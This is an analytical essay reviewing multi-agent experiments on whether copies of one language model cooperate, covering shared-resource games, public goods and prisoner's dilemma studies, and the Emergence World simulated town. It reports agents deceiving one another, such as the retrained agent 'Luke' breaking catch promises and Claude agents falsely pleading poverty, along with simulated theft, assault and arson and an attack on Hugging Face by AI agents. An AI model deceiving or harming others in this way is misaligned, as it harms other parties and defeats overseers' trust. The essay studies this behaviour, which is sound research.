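Some evidence suggests that agents overuse a shared resource by mistake. Piatti and colleagues found that groups did significantly better when the agents considered what would happen if everyone took too much. Copies have a special reason to think this way because the others will probably do the same, which is the idea behind superrationality. But the added instruction also stated the largest amount each agent could safely take, so the agents may have benefited from that number rather than from the moral reasoning.

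GovSim gave every agent its own income, so it can't show whether copies emptied the lake because of bad arithmetic or because they had separate scores. Scoring the copies on the group's total catch would help to settle this. If they emptied the lake just as often, bad arithmetic would be the likely cause, and if they preserved it, the cause would be the separate scores in GovSim.

### Telling a model that it is playing itself

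Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when they think they are facing themselves. They used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to give to a common pool. Each of two players receives 10 points per round and gives between 0 and 10 of them. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it evenly. A player that gives C points when the two together give T ends the round with

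(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

| | B gives 10 | B gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives 10** | 16, 16 | 8, 18 |
| **A gives 0** | 18, 8 | 10, 10 |

For each point A gives, A and B each receive 0.8. A loses 0.2 per point given, but the pair's total rises by 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, which the models played for twenty rounds.

In Study 1, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Long and Teplica told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games for every combination. In half of the conditions they told each model that it was playing another AI agent, and in the other half they told it, falsely, that it was playing itself. Study 2 repeated this with different wording. No model actually faced a copy of itself, so these studies measure the effect of believing that one does.

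The table shows how much more or less a model gave per round when it thought it was playing itself, in pairs where both models had the same kind of instruction.

| Model | Study 1: collective | Study 1: rules only | Study 1: selfish | Study 2: collective | Study 2: rules only | Study 2: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
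| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, models with the collective instruction gave less when told they were playing themselves, and models with the selfish instruction gave more. The largest change was an increase of 4.2 points by Qwen3 with the selfish instruction, playing against Llama 4 with the collective one. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were responding to the idea of an equally capable opponent, which some mentioned in their reasoning.

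There may be a simpler explanation for why the "selfish" models in Study 1 gave more when told they were playing themselves. The full prompts in the paper's appendix leave out the instruction to be selfish only in that case, while the main text's version of the prompt includes it. If the models received the appendix version, they gave more because nobody had told them to be selfish.

Study 2 is consistent with that explanation, because all its prompts contain the instruction and the large increases disappeared. The average difference was at most 1.3 points in every pairing. However, Long and Teplica had also stopped asking the models for reasoning and reminding them in every round whom they were playing. In one game, Sonnet 4 had counted seven reminders and interpreted them as increasing emphasis on competition.

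Study 3 was the first to use real copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions, in 50 games per condition. The pool still grew by a factor of 1.6, but it was now split four ways, so a giver got back only 0.4 of each point and lost 0.6, three times as much as before. If all four gave everything, each would get 16, but a copy that kept its points while the other three gave theirs would get 22.

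| Model | Collective instruction | Rules only | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Gave up to 2.5 points more | Gave more in the first half | No significant change |
| Llama 4 | Gave up to 1.5 points more | No significant change | Gave less, and stopped giving earlier |
| Qwen3 | Gave more for five rounds | No significant change | Gave up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

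Long and Teplica count 7 of the 12 results as significant, although their descriptions identify only 6. Most of the significant changes were increases in giving. But for models with the collective instruction, this reverses Study 1, where they gave less when told they were playing themselves.

Some of the increase may also come from the wording. The uninformed copies read that they would play "against" three other AIs, their "opponents". The informed copies read that they would play "with" three others of their own model, and their instructions didn't mention opponents. The researchers could have removed this difference by telling one group that it was playing with three Sonnet 4s and another that it was playing with three GPT-4os.

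This is the only study here with a control for being told that the other players are copies. It gives little support to the idea that a model will cooperate with its copies because it recognises them. It also can't show whether being copies makes a difference, since the players in Study 3 were copies in every condition. Payoffs were individual throughout. The collective instruction came closest to a shared-outcome objective, and even then Qwen3 copies settled at about 8 points out of 10.

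### The same copies as team-mates and rivals

Tonini and Galke (2025) came closer to comparing own-share and shared-outcome objectives in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. They ran tournaments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which all six players used the same small model. The prompt gave the same payoffs as the rubble game: 3 each if both players cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if they chose differently. A table in the paper gives slightly different numbers. The prompt called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the words would not influence the models.

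The game had three versions, each with a different goal. In the first, each player's goal was the highest personal score, and it played all the others. In the second, the players formed two teams of three, and each team's goal was the highest team score. Players faced only the other team. In the third, the goal was both a high team score and a high personal score, and players faced team-mates as well as rivals.

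| Model | Personal score | Team score, rivals only | Both scores, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In two of the three models, copies with a personal goal cooperated only about a fifth of the time, so sharing a program did not lead them to reason superrationally. Two copies that independently cooperated 22 per cent of the time would average 1.6 points each per round, instead of the 3 they could have had by both cooperating.

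A team goal gives team-mates a reason to cooperate. Together they get 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so each should cooperate whatever the other does. The goal gives no such reason to cooperate with rivals. Tonini and Galke found that the rise in the third version came mainly from matches between team-mates, and that the difference was largest in Phi4. Players treated rivals differently from team-mates even though all of them ran on the same weights.

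That supports the view that objectives matter more than a shared program. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of objectives, because the team-mates also had to pursue their personal scores and adding a team goal meant adding an enemy. Cogito also behaved differently. It was the most cooperative model but did worst on questions about how the game worked, so it may not have understood the effects of its choices.

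### A habit that looks like strategy

Copies that cooperate may not be responding to their payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game about preventing a disaster. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, the disaster destroys all their savings with probability p.

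An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only if

40(1 − p) < 20

which means that p must be above one half. Players who understood the game and cared about their average payoff would give nothing at low risk and 20 units each at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models. For each model, six copies played ten games at each of eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty.

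| Model | Average gift per copy at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% |

Four of the five models gave heavily even when there was no disaster to prevent. Giving then left the giver with less and helped nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it. Four of the models also gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. When the risk was 10 per cent, Gemini copies could have kept an average of 36 units each by giving nothing, but they contributed equally and kept 20 each. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules responded to the risk. Half of them succeeded when it was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

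The Qwen3 copies show how a shared habit can make a whole group fail. They typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six players who do this give 108 units in total and miss the target of 120.

Changing the stated objective had a limited effect. When the prompt said that a player's own cash was all that mattered, Claude and Gemini copies gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units each at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk (7.7 units) and its full share at high risk (20.1). Several models correctly identified which plan paid better when Huynh and colleagues asked them separately, but they kept giving the same amount. A very cautious player might still give at 10 per cent risk, but not at zero.

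A defender of the harmony claim can argue that a shared habit of equal shares is an advantage because copies don't need to negotiate it. But someone who watched only Gemini copies might think the copies had weighed the risks and agreed on a fair plan, when they would have done the same even if the plan were pointless.

The habit's success also depends on the other players. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but when a Qwen3 player replaced one copy, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because an exact split leaves no margin for one missed payment. The games varied the risk, as a fair test requires. However, Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a goal of maximising the group's payoff, so we don't know whether a shared objective would have made the copies any less rigid.

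### One altered copy at the lake

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) uses the GovSim fishery to study how descriptions of AI users affect a model. Kumar and colleagues wrote thousands of artificial documents portraying people who use AI to help others, and matching documents portraying people who use it to exploit others. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-32B on the two sets, then had agents fish in groups of five for a simulated year, each aiming to maximise its own long-term income.

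| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five agents trained on helpful users | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five agents trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original, one trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

The first three rows describe groups of true copies. The five original agents had identical weights, instructions and objectives, as did the five trained on exploitative users, but one kind of group preserved the lake in every run and the other soon destroyed it. This is strong evidence against the broadest form of the harmony claim, that a shared program is enough to prevent conflict.

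Being alike made things worse for agents trained on exploitative users. In mixed groups, such an agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. Five catches of that size would total more than 116 tons, but the lake holds only 100.

The mixed groups also show clearer hostility than the other language model games. In every run, the exploitative agent privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. In 82 per cent of the months that followed a promise, it broke the limit it had promised to keep. In one run, an agent called Luke took 30 tons, agreed to take 10 next time, and then decided on 12 because the excess "can be easily explained away". It told the others it hadn't meant any harm, and the lake collapsed in the fourth month.

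Luke was no longer a copy of the agents it deceived, because extra training had changed its weights. The colony of robots faces the same danger if somebody retrains a single member. The original agents had no trouble with each other and discussed everyone's catches each month, but this didn't protect them from Luke.

Some of these results are uncertain. Agents trained on helpful users did worse as a group than the original model, which would be surprising if the training had only made them kinder. The retrained models sometimes failed to answer in the required format, even after extra practice, so these failures may account for some of the collapses. There were also only five runs with the original agents. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with another model, OLMo, groups of agents running the original version collapsed about half the time.

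### From four agents to hundreds

Most of these groups are far smaller than a colony of a hundred. Asking a model for a decision in every round is expensive, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked for whole strategies instead. They prompted a model to describe either a collective or a selfish strategy and then turn the description into a short program. They collected 512 strategies of each kind from three models for each of three games, and formed groups of 4 to 256.

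The players in such a group are only loosely copies, because the same model wrote a different program for each one. They also could not talk to each other, and the only information they received was how many others had cooperated in the last round.

The incentive to keep points grows with group size. In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 point or give it to a pool that is doubled and split equally among all players. In a group of n players, giving a point returns 2/n of a point to the giver. This is half a point among four players but only about 0.03 among 64, so a giver in the larger group loses nearly the whole point unless others give too.

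Even groups of purely selfish programs behaved differently depending on which model wrote them. Those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did fairly well in the public goods game, while those from GPT-5.4 Mini came close to the worst possible result. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, groups of purely collective programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT did well at every size, but Gemini's achieved only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. Changing the model could therefore matter as much as changing the instructions.

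A third game shows a coordination failure among programs that were trying to help. Everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and each player that doesn't contribute gets 1 extra point. In a group of four, the best result is for exactly two to contribute, for a total of 10 points. If all four contribute, the total is 8. Collective programs tended to contribute too often, and groups did best when only about half of the programs were collective. Like the robots at the narrow door, the programs needed to do different things but had no label or signal for deciding who should do what.

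Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users whose agents earned more. When the agents played in groups of four, welfare ended at 65, 57 and 91 per cent of its possible range in the three games. In groups of 64, it ended at 4, 23 and 15 per cent, and most users had switched to selfish agents. If an operator starts with a hundred cooperative programs but keeps replacing the lowest earners with copies of the highest, it is selecting for programs that pursue their own share, which could affect how long the colony stays peaceful.

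### Bidding against a twin

In one of the games that Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave to agents running on Gemini, the agents bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of all bids. Suppose that two agents value the whole resource at 2. If they bid x₁ and x₂, the first agent gets

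2x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and each ends up with 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half of the resource but pays less for it, and ends up with 0.9. But an agent whose rival bids 0.1 can do better by raising its own bid to about 0.35, which gives it 1.21 and leaves the rival with 0.35.

Copies told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Copies told to maximise their total over many rounds did not reliably cooperate either, because they changed their bids very slowly and the result depended on where they started. The copies cooperated when the prompt explained that everyone gains if all lower their bids, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to cooperate when given the chance. Since the prompt describes a cooperative strategy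 almost completely, the result may show only that the copies can follow advice.

In a related game about how much to produce, the agents began to exploit each other as the last round approached. Cooperation ended abruptly if one agent valued the good much more than the other did. With more than two agents, it also broke down when they could see only the total of everyone's choices, even though that total was all they needed to work out their payoffs.

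When an agent didn't know how much its rival valued the good, it assumed that the rival was in the same position as itself. This assumption is correct for two robots with the same job and the same length of route, and it can help them find a fair split. But copies in different positions will misjudge each other if they rely on it.

### The missing comparison

Set against the requirements of a fair test, the studies have different strengths but share one gap.

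| Study | Same weights | Payoffs | What varied | Told and untold copies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | No | Individual | Supply of apples | No |
| Piatti and colleagues | Yes | Individual | Type of resource | No |
| Long and Teplica, Study 3 | Yes | Individual | Instructions | Yes |
| Tonini and Galke | Yes | Individual, with a team goal in two versions | Goal and opponents | No |
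| Huynh and colleagues | Yes, in uniform groups | Individual | Risk of disaster | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes, in uniform groups | Individual | Training of the agents | No |
| Willis and colleagues | Same model, different programs | Individual, with a group goal in some prompts | Group size and mix | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Individual | Advice and valuations | No |

None of these games gave copies a common payoff. They support the part of the objection that concerns scarcity, since copies that each pursued their own share often took too much or gave too little. But the original Qwen3 agents looked after their lake, and Gemini's copies shared costs evenly. The narrower harmony claim, about copies that all pursue one shared outcome, remains almost untested. No game gave copies with a common goal conflicting evidence about how to reach it, as in the dispute over the coolant valve.

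The missing test would not be hard to run. In the four-player public goods game, the experimenter could add up everyone's points and give each copy a quarter of the total. Each point given would then raise every copy's payoff by 0.15, instead of lowering the giver's by 0.6. Gathering would be a better choice, though, because its agents have a weapon, a beam that removes the other agent. Two agents with the same weights could play once for their own apples and once for the pair's total, at several levels of apple supply. With a shared score, removing the other agent can never increase what the pair could collect, however few apples there are. A defender of the harmony claim should therefore expect the copies to stop using the beam. If they kept firing, the experimenter could give both the same full view of the field to find out whether they had misread the situation or were repeating a habit.

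## Test copies of one model in long-running simulated societies

Copies of a model have more time to build up grudges or friendships in a simulated society than in a short game. They keep memories for days or weeks and choose for themselves whom to help or harm. Two forerunners were Smallville (2023), in which Stanford researchers had 25 language-model agents share a virtual town for two days, and Project Sid (2024), in which the company Altera AI put a large population of agents into Minecraft for four hours. Each used only one company's models, so neither could show how much the choice of model matters.

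Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Emergence World*. The team, from the New York company Emergence AI, ran five versions of one virtual town for up to 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four versions, a single model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had agents from all four models. The map, rules, roles and starting resources were the same in all five.

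### What the agents needed and what they could do

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging takes credits. Every agent starts with three, and every few days the agents describe their achievements to one another and vote on who should get more. They can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, so one theft can leave an agent unable to recharge.

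The town also has a government. Any agent can propose a new rule or the permanent removal of another agent, and a proposal passes if at least 70 per cent of the agents support it.

The instructions both encourage and forbid violence. Besides energy, each agent has to maintain its "influence", which it can do by writing blog posts, getting proposals accepted, or asserting dominance with punches and threats. In the same passage, agents also read a warning that physical violence is criminal. Some roles also encourage conflict. The "conflict mediator" has instructions to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary, and the "resource strategist" may use its credits to destabilise rivals.

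Akkil and colleagues counted three things as crimes: punches, thefts and arson. Each has its own software tool, so they could count crimes directly from the log of the agents' actions. Failed attempts, threats and lies don't count. Before the paper appeared, Gizmodo complained that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime.

The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own post on the study, and the other figures come from the paper. The last column counts the times an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the town's accounts showed that it had some.

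| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Proven false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. The Grok and Gemini worlds both averaged roughly 46 crimes a day, although Grok's has the worst reputation of the five because it ended early.

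These results refute the broadest form of the harmony claim, that identical AI systems never come into conflict. The simulated fishery had already put it in doubt. One group of ten agents with identical weights committed robbery, assault and arson over two weeks, while another group of ten, also identical to one another, had no recorded crime. Each row describes only one run, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim.

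Low crime also did not ensure survival. All the Gemini agents were still alive after 683 crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents died out after committing two. According to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions needed to survive. They also cast no votes, though there were proposals to vote on. None of the ten copies differed enough from the others to keep the society going, just as the robots all mistake the same ground for solid.

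The low count also doesn't show that the GPT-5-mini agents were especially gentle. Violations made up 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 5.3 per cent for Gemini's agents. Their violation rate was about a thirteenth of that of Gemini's agents, but they committed less than a three-hundredth as many crimes. Most of the remaining gap comes from how few actions they took before they died.

### Lies in the peaceful world

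Claude's world had no crimes, but it had more proven lies than any other. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits, was about to shut down, and needed one credit from each of them, while the accounts showed that it still had credits to spend. If depriving one another counts as conflict, these agents were attempting conflict. Each had its own balance to protect, so it had the same kind of reason to lie about its need as an own-share robot has to bluff about its strength.

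Akkil and colleagues found the lies by using another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to review all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds. They then checked its accusations against records of credits, votes and proposals, and many failed. In Gemini's world, for example, the model had flagged an agent for fabricating a story about theft and arson when the story was true.

In Claude's world, the model flagged 29 actions. The researchers set aside 11 of these because they were part of two experiments, announced by the agents, in which agents spread false claims to study how others reacted. The other 18 were real frauds. However, a lie told to five neighbours counted as five actions, and all 29 flagged actions came from only about six episodes.

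Claude's agents also had more time to lie than Grok's. Claude's made 18 false pleas in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, while Grok's made four in four days, or one a day. Gemini's total may be too low, since the judge came from the same family of models and may have been more lenient. So the figures don't show that Claude is the least honest of the four models, but they do show that a world without crimes can contain conflict.

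These lies also appeared late. The judge flagged nothing in Claude's world during the first nine days, so a week-long study would have found no sign of deception among the ten copies. Akkil and colleagues argue that each world's outcome was already visible in its first week, which seems right for violence and survival but not for deception.

The agents' political agreement is harder to interpret. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. They added 32 articles to the town's constitution, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public claims be testable. Emergence AI describes the voting as rubber-stamping. The agents' instructions were to weigh each proposal and not to approve everything, so the agreement looks more like a shared habit than obedience.

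But the voting rule probably exaggerates the agreement. A proposer counts as a supporter, and a proposal passes automatically once six others vote for it, so up to three of the ten agents might oppose it without voting. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation. Some opponents would probably have voted before the sixth supporter did, so there can't have been much hidden opposition, but true support could well have been below 98 per cent.

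### How one punch becomes a crime wave

The Grok agents began fighting within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. By the end of the first day, five of the ten agents had broken the rules.

In an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil said that an agent that received a hug tended to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes also spread from agent to agent.

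A simple calculation shows why this could make societies of copies turn out so differently. Suppose each crime provokes r more on average. If r is below 1, one unprovoked crime leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

The expected total is 2 crimes if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Copies of one model all have much the same tendency to retaliate, so a moderate difference in that tendency between two models can produce a very large difference in crime between their societies.

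Mixing the models would reduce the extremes. If three agents have an r of 0.9 and seven have an r of 0.1, and each crime is equally likely to provoke any of them, the average is 0.34. One unprovoked crime then results in only about 1.5 crimes in total. The three agents with the higher r retaliate as readily as before, but most of the agents they target rarely retaliate. Akkil and colleagues didn't measure r, so this is only a possible mechanism.

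Differences in ability may also have contributed. To save money, the researchers used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and the Grok agents ran on a version without extended reasoning. An agent that doesn't think through the consequences may start a fight it would otherwise avoid. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Grok models in general are violent or that Claude models are peaceful.

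### Familiar models in unfamiliar company

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Its crime total is uncertain because the company's post gives 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither explains the difference. The paper also gives two different totals, 28 and 56, for acts of arson by one agent, Flora.

The percentages below show how often each model's agents broke the rules, as a share of everything they did.

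| Model | In a world of its own | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call the effect "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They think the mostly law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, while the Claude agents became less restrained. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe habits from its peers.

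The Claude figure comes from one agent's behaviour on one day. Kade, the town's risk researcher, made one threat and committed two thefts, all against Flora, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the public library. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. In Claude's own world, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. At its mixed-world rate, it would have had about a 26 per cent chance of doing so, so Kade's own record is weak evidence that its behaviour changed. But none of the other nine agents in Claude's world committed a crime either, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

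Even if the difference is real, Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours. Nobody in Claude's world burned down its home, so the same model with the same tendency to retaliate would have looked peaceful there. Peace among copies may therefore depend on none of them ever being provoked. A single faulty copy could provoke the others, as the retrained agent did in the simulated fishery.

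The Grok agents' drop from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent may be partly due to their roles in the mixed world rather than to the other models around them. In their own world they filled all ten roles, but in the mixed world they were the scientist, the intelligence specialist and an engineer called the capability architect. Gemini agents were the conflict mediator and resource strategist, roles that make confrontation more likely.

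Akkil and colleagues reply that the violations depend on the model and not the role. They note that the risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed world, but in 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok in Grok's own world. The gap is large, but it concerns only one role, and the two agents also lived in different worlds. Comparing the scientist, the specialist and the architect in Grok's world with the same three in the mixed world would better test whether the surrounding agents made the difference.

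The three Gemini agents behaved very differently even though they lived in the same town. Flora broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions and Mira in 3.1 per cent. Flora and Mira together committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. Anchor had the role of conflict mediator, which called for confrontation, yet it broke the rules in only 0.6 per cent of its actions. Knowing that an agent ran on Gemini, or even what its role called for, would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

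### What the ten agents did not share

A defender of the harmony claim can object that none of these worlds tested its narrower version. The ten agents in a world shared weights, but their instructions gave them different roles and personalities. Emergence AI says the environment as a whole had no goal. Each agent had to earn its own energy. Its instructions gave it the personal aim of thriving and finding fulfilment, but also included a request to consider the good of the community.

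Differences between the agents' roles can't explain why Gemini's world was violent and Claude's was not, because both worlds had the same set of roles. But they may explain why the agents in either world had anything to fight about. When Blackbox punched Anchor, both were copies of Grok, but one had instructions to take what it could and the other had instructions to stir up conflict.

The worlds also fall short of a fair test in other ways. Unlike most of the games, they offered many ways to do harm, but the researchers didn't vary the energy supply to see whether scarcity caused the crime. They also didn't vary what the agents knew about each other. Each agent's instructions named the model it ran on but listed its neighbours only by name, wealth and location, so an agent in Claude's world might never have realised that it lived among copies of itself.

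The researchers could run a much better test in the same town by giving all ten agents one role and one shared balance of credits for recharging, so that they survived or died out together. The agents would then gain nothing by stealing or begging. If the Gemini agents still punched one another and burned down the library, separate interests could not be the cause.

The closest current example of agents with a common project is AI Village, a long-running experiment by the non-profit AI Digest, but its agents are not copies of one model. Shaastra describes 15 agents, built on different companies' models, testing a video game they had made together. When a GPT agent struggled with the game, a DeepSeek agent appointed itself taskmaster and harshly demanded progress reports every 30 seconds. The agents are mostly cooperative, but observers have also seen frustration and deception.

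The published numbers from Emergence World come from one representative run of each world. The company says that it ran each configuration several times, without saying how many, and that the figures varied but the worlds kept the same general character. Akkil and colleagues warn against ranking models from these results. They have released the prompts and logs, so other researchers can check the counts and repeat the runs.

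The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as a startup that makes AI for businesses. The company's post ends by arguing that autonomous systems need mathematically verified safety designs, and a firm that builds such systems may profit if customers agree. This interest is a reason to want an independent repeat of the experiment, though it isn't evidence that the company miscounted.

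Outside experts have mostly taken the results as a warning about control. Infobae's *En un experimento fallido, dos agentes de IA se ‘enamoraron’* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav saw a risk of agents departing from their script and breaking rules. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, said such unpredictability conflicts with the basic idea that machines should behave as designed. Neither remark is about whether the agents were copies.

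### Partners in arson

Flora and Mira, two Gemini agents with the same weights, got along for most of the run. According to Infobae, they declared themselves a couple, grew disillusioned with how others governed the town, and together set fire to its town hall, its pier and an office tower, harming the rest of the town.

Real agents have also cooperated in ways that harmed outsiders. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had worked together in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These agents may not all have run on the same model.

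In the simulated town, the other agents responded by passing a law on removing agents. By then Mira had broken off the relationship. When the town voted on whether to remove Mira, Mira cast the deciding vote in favour.
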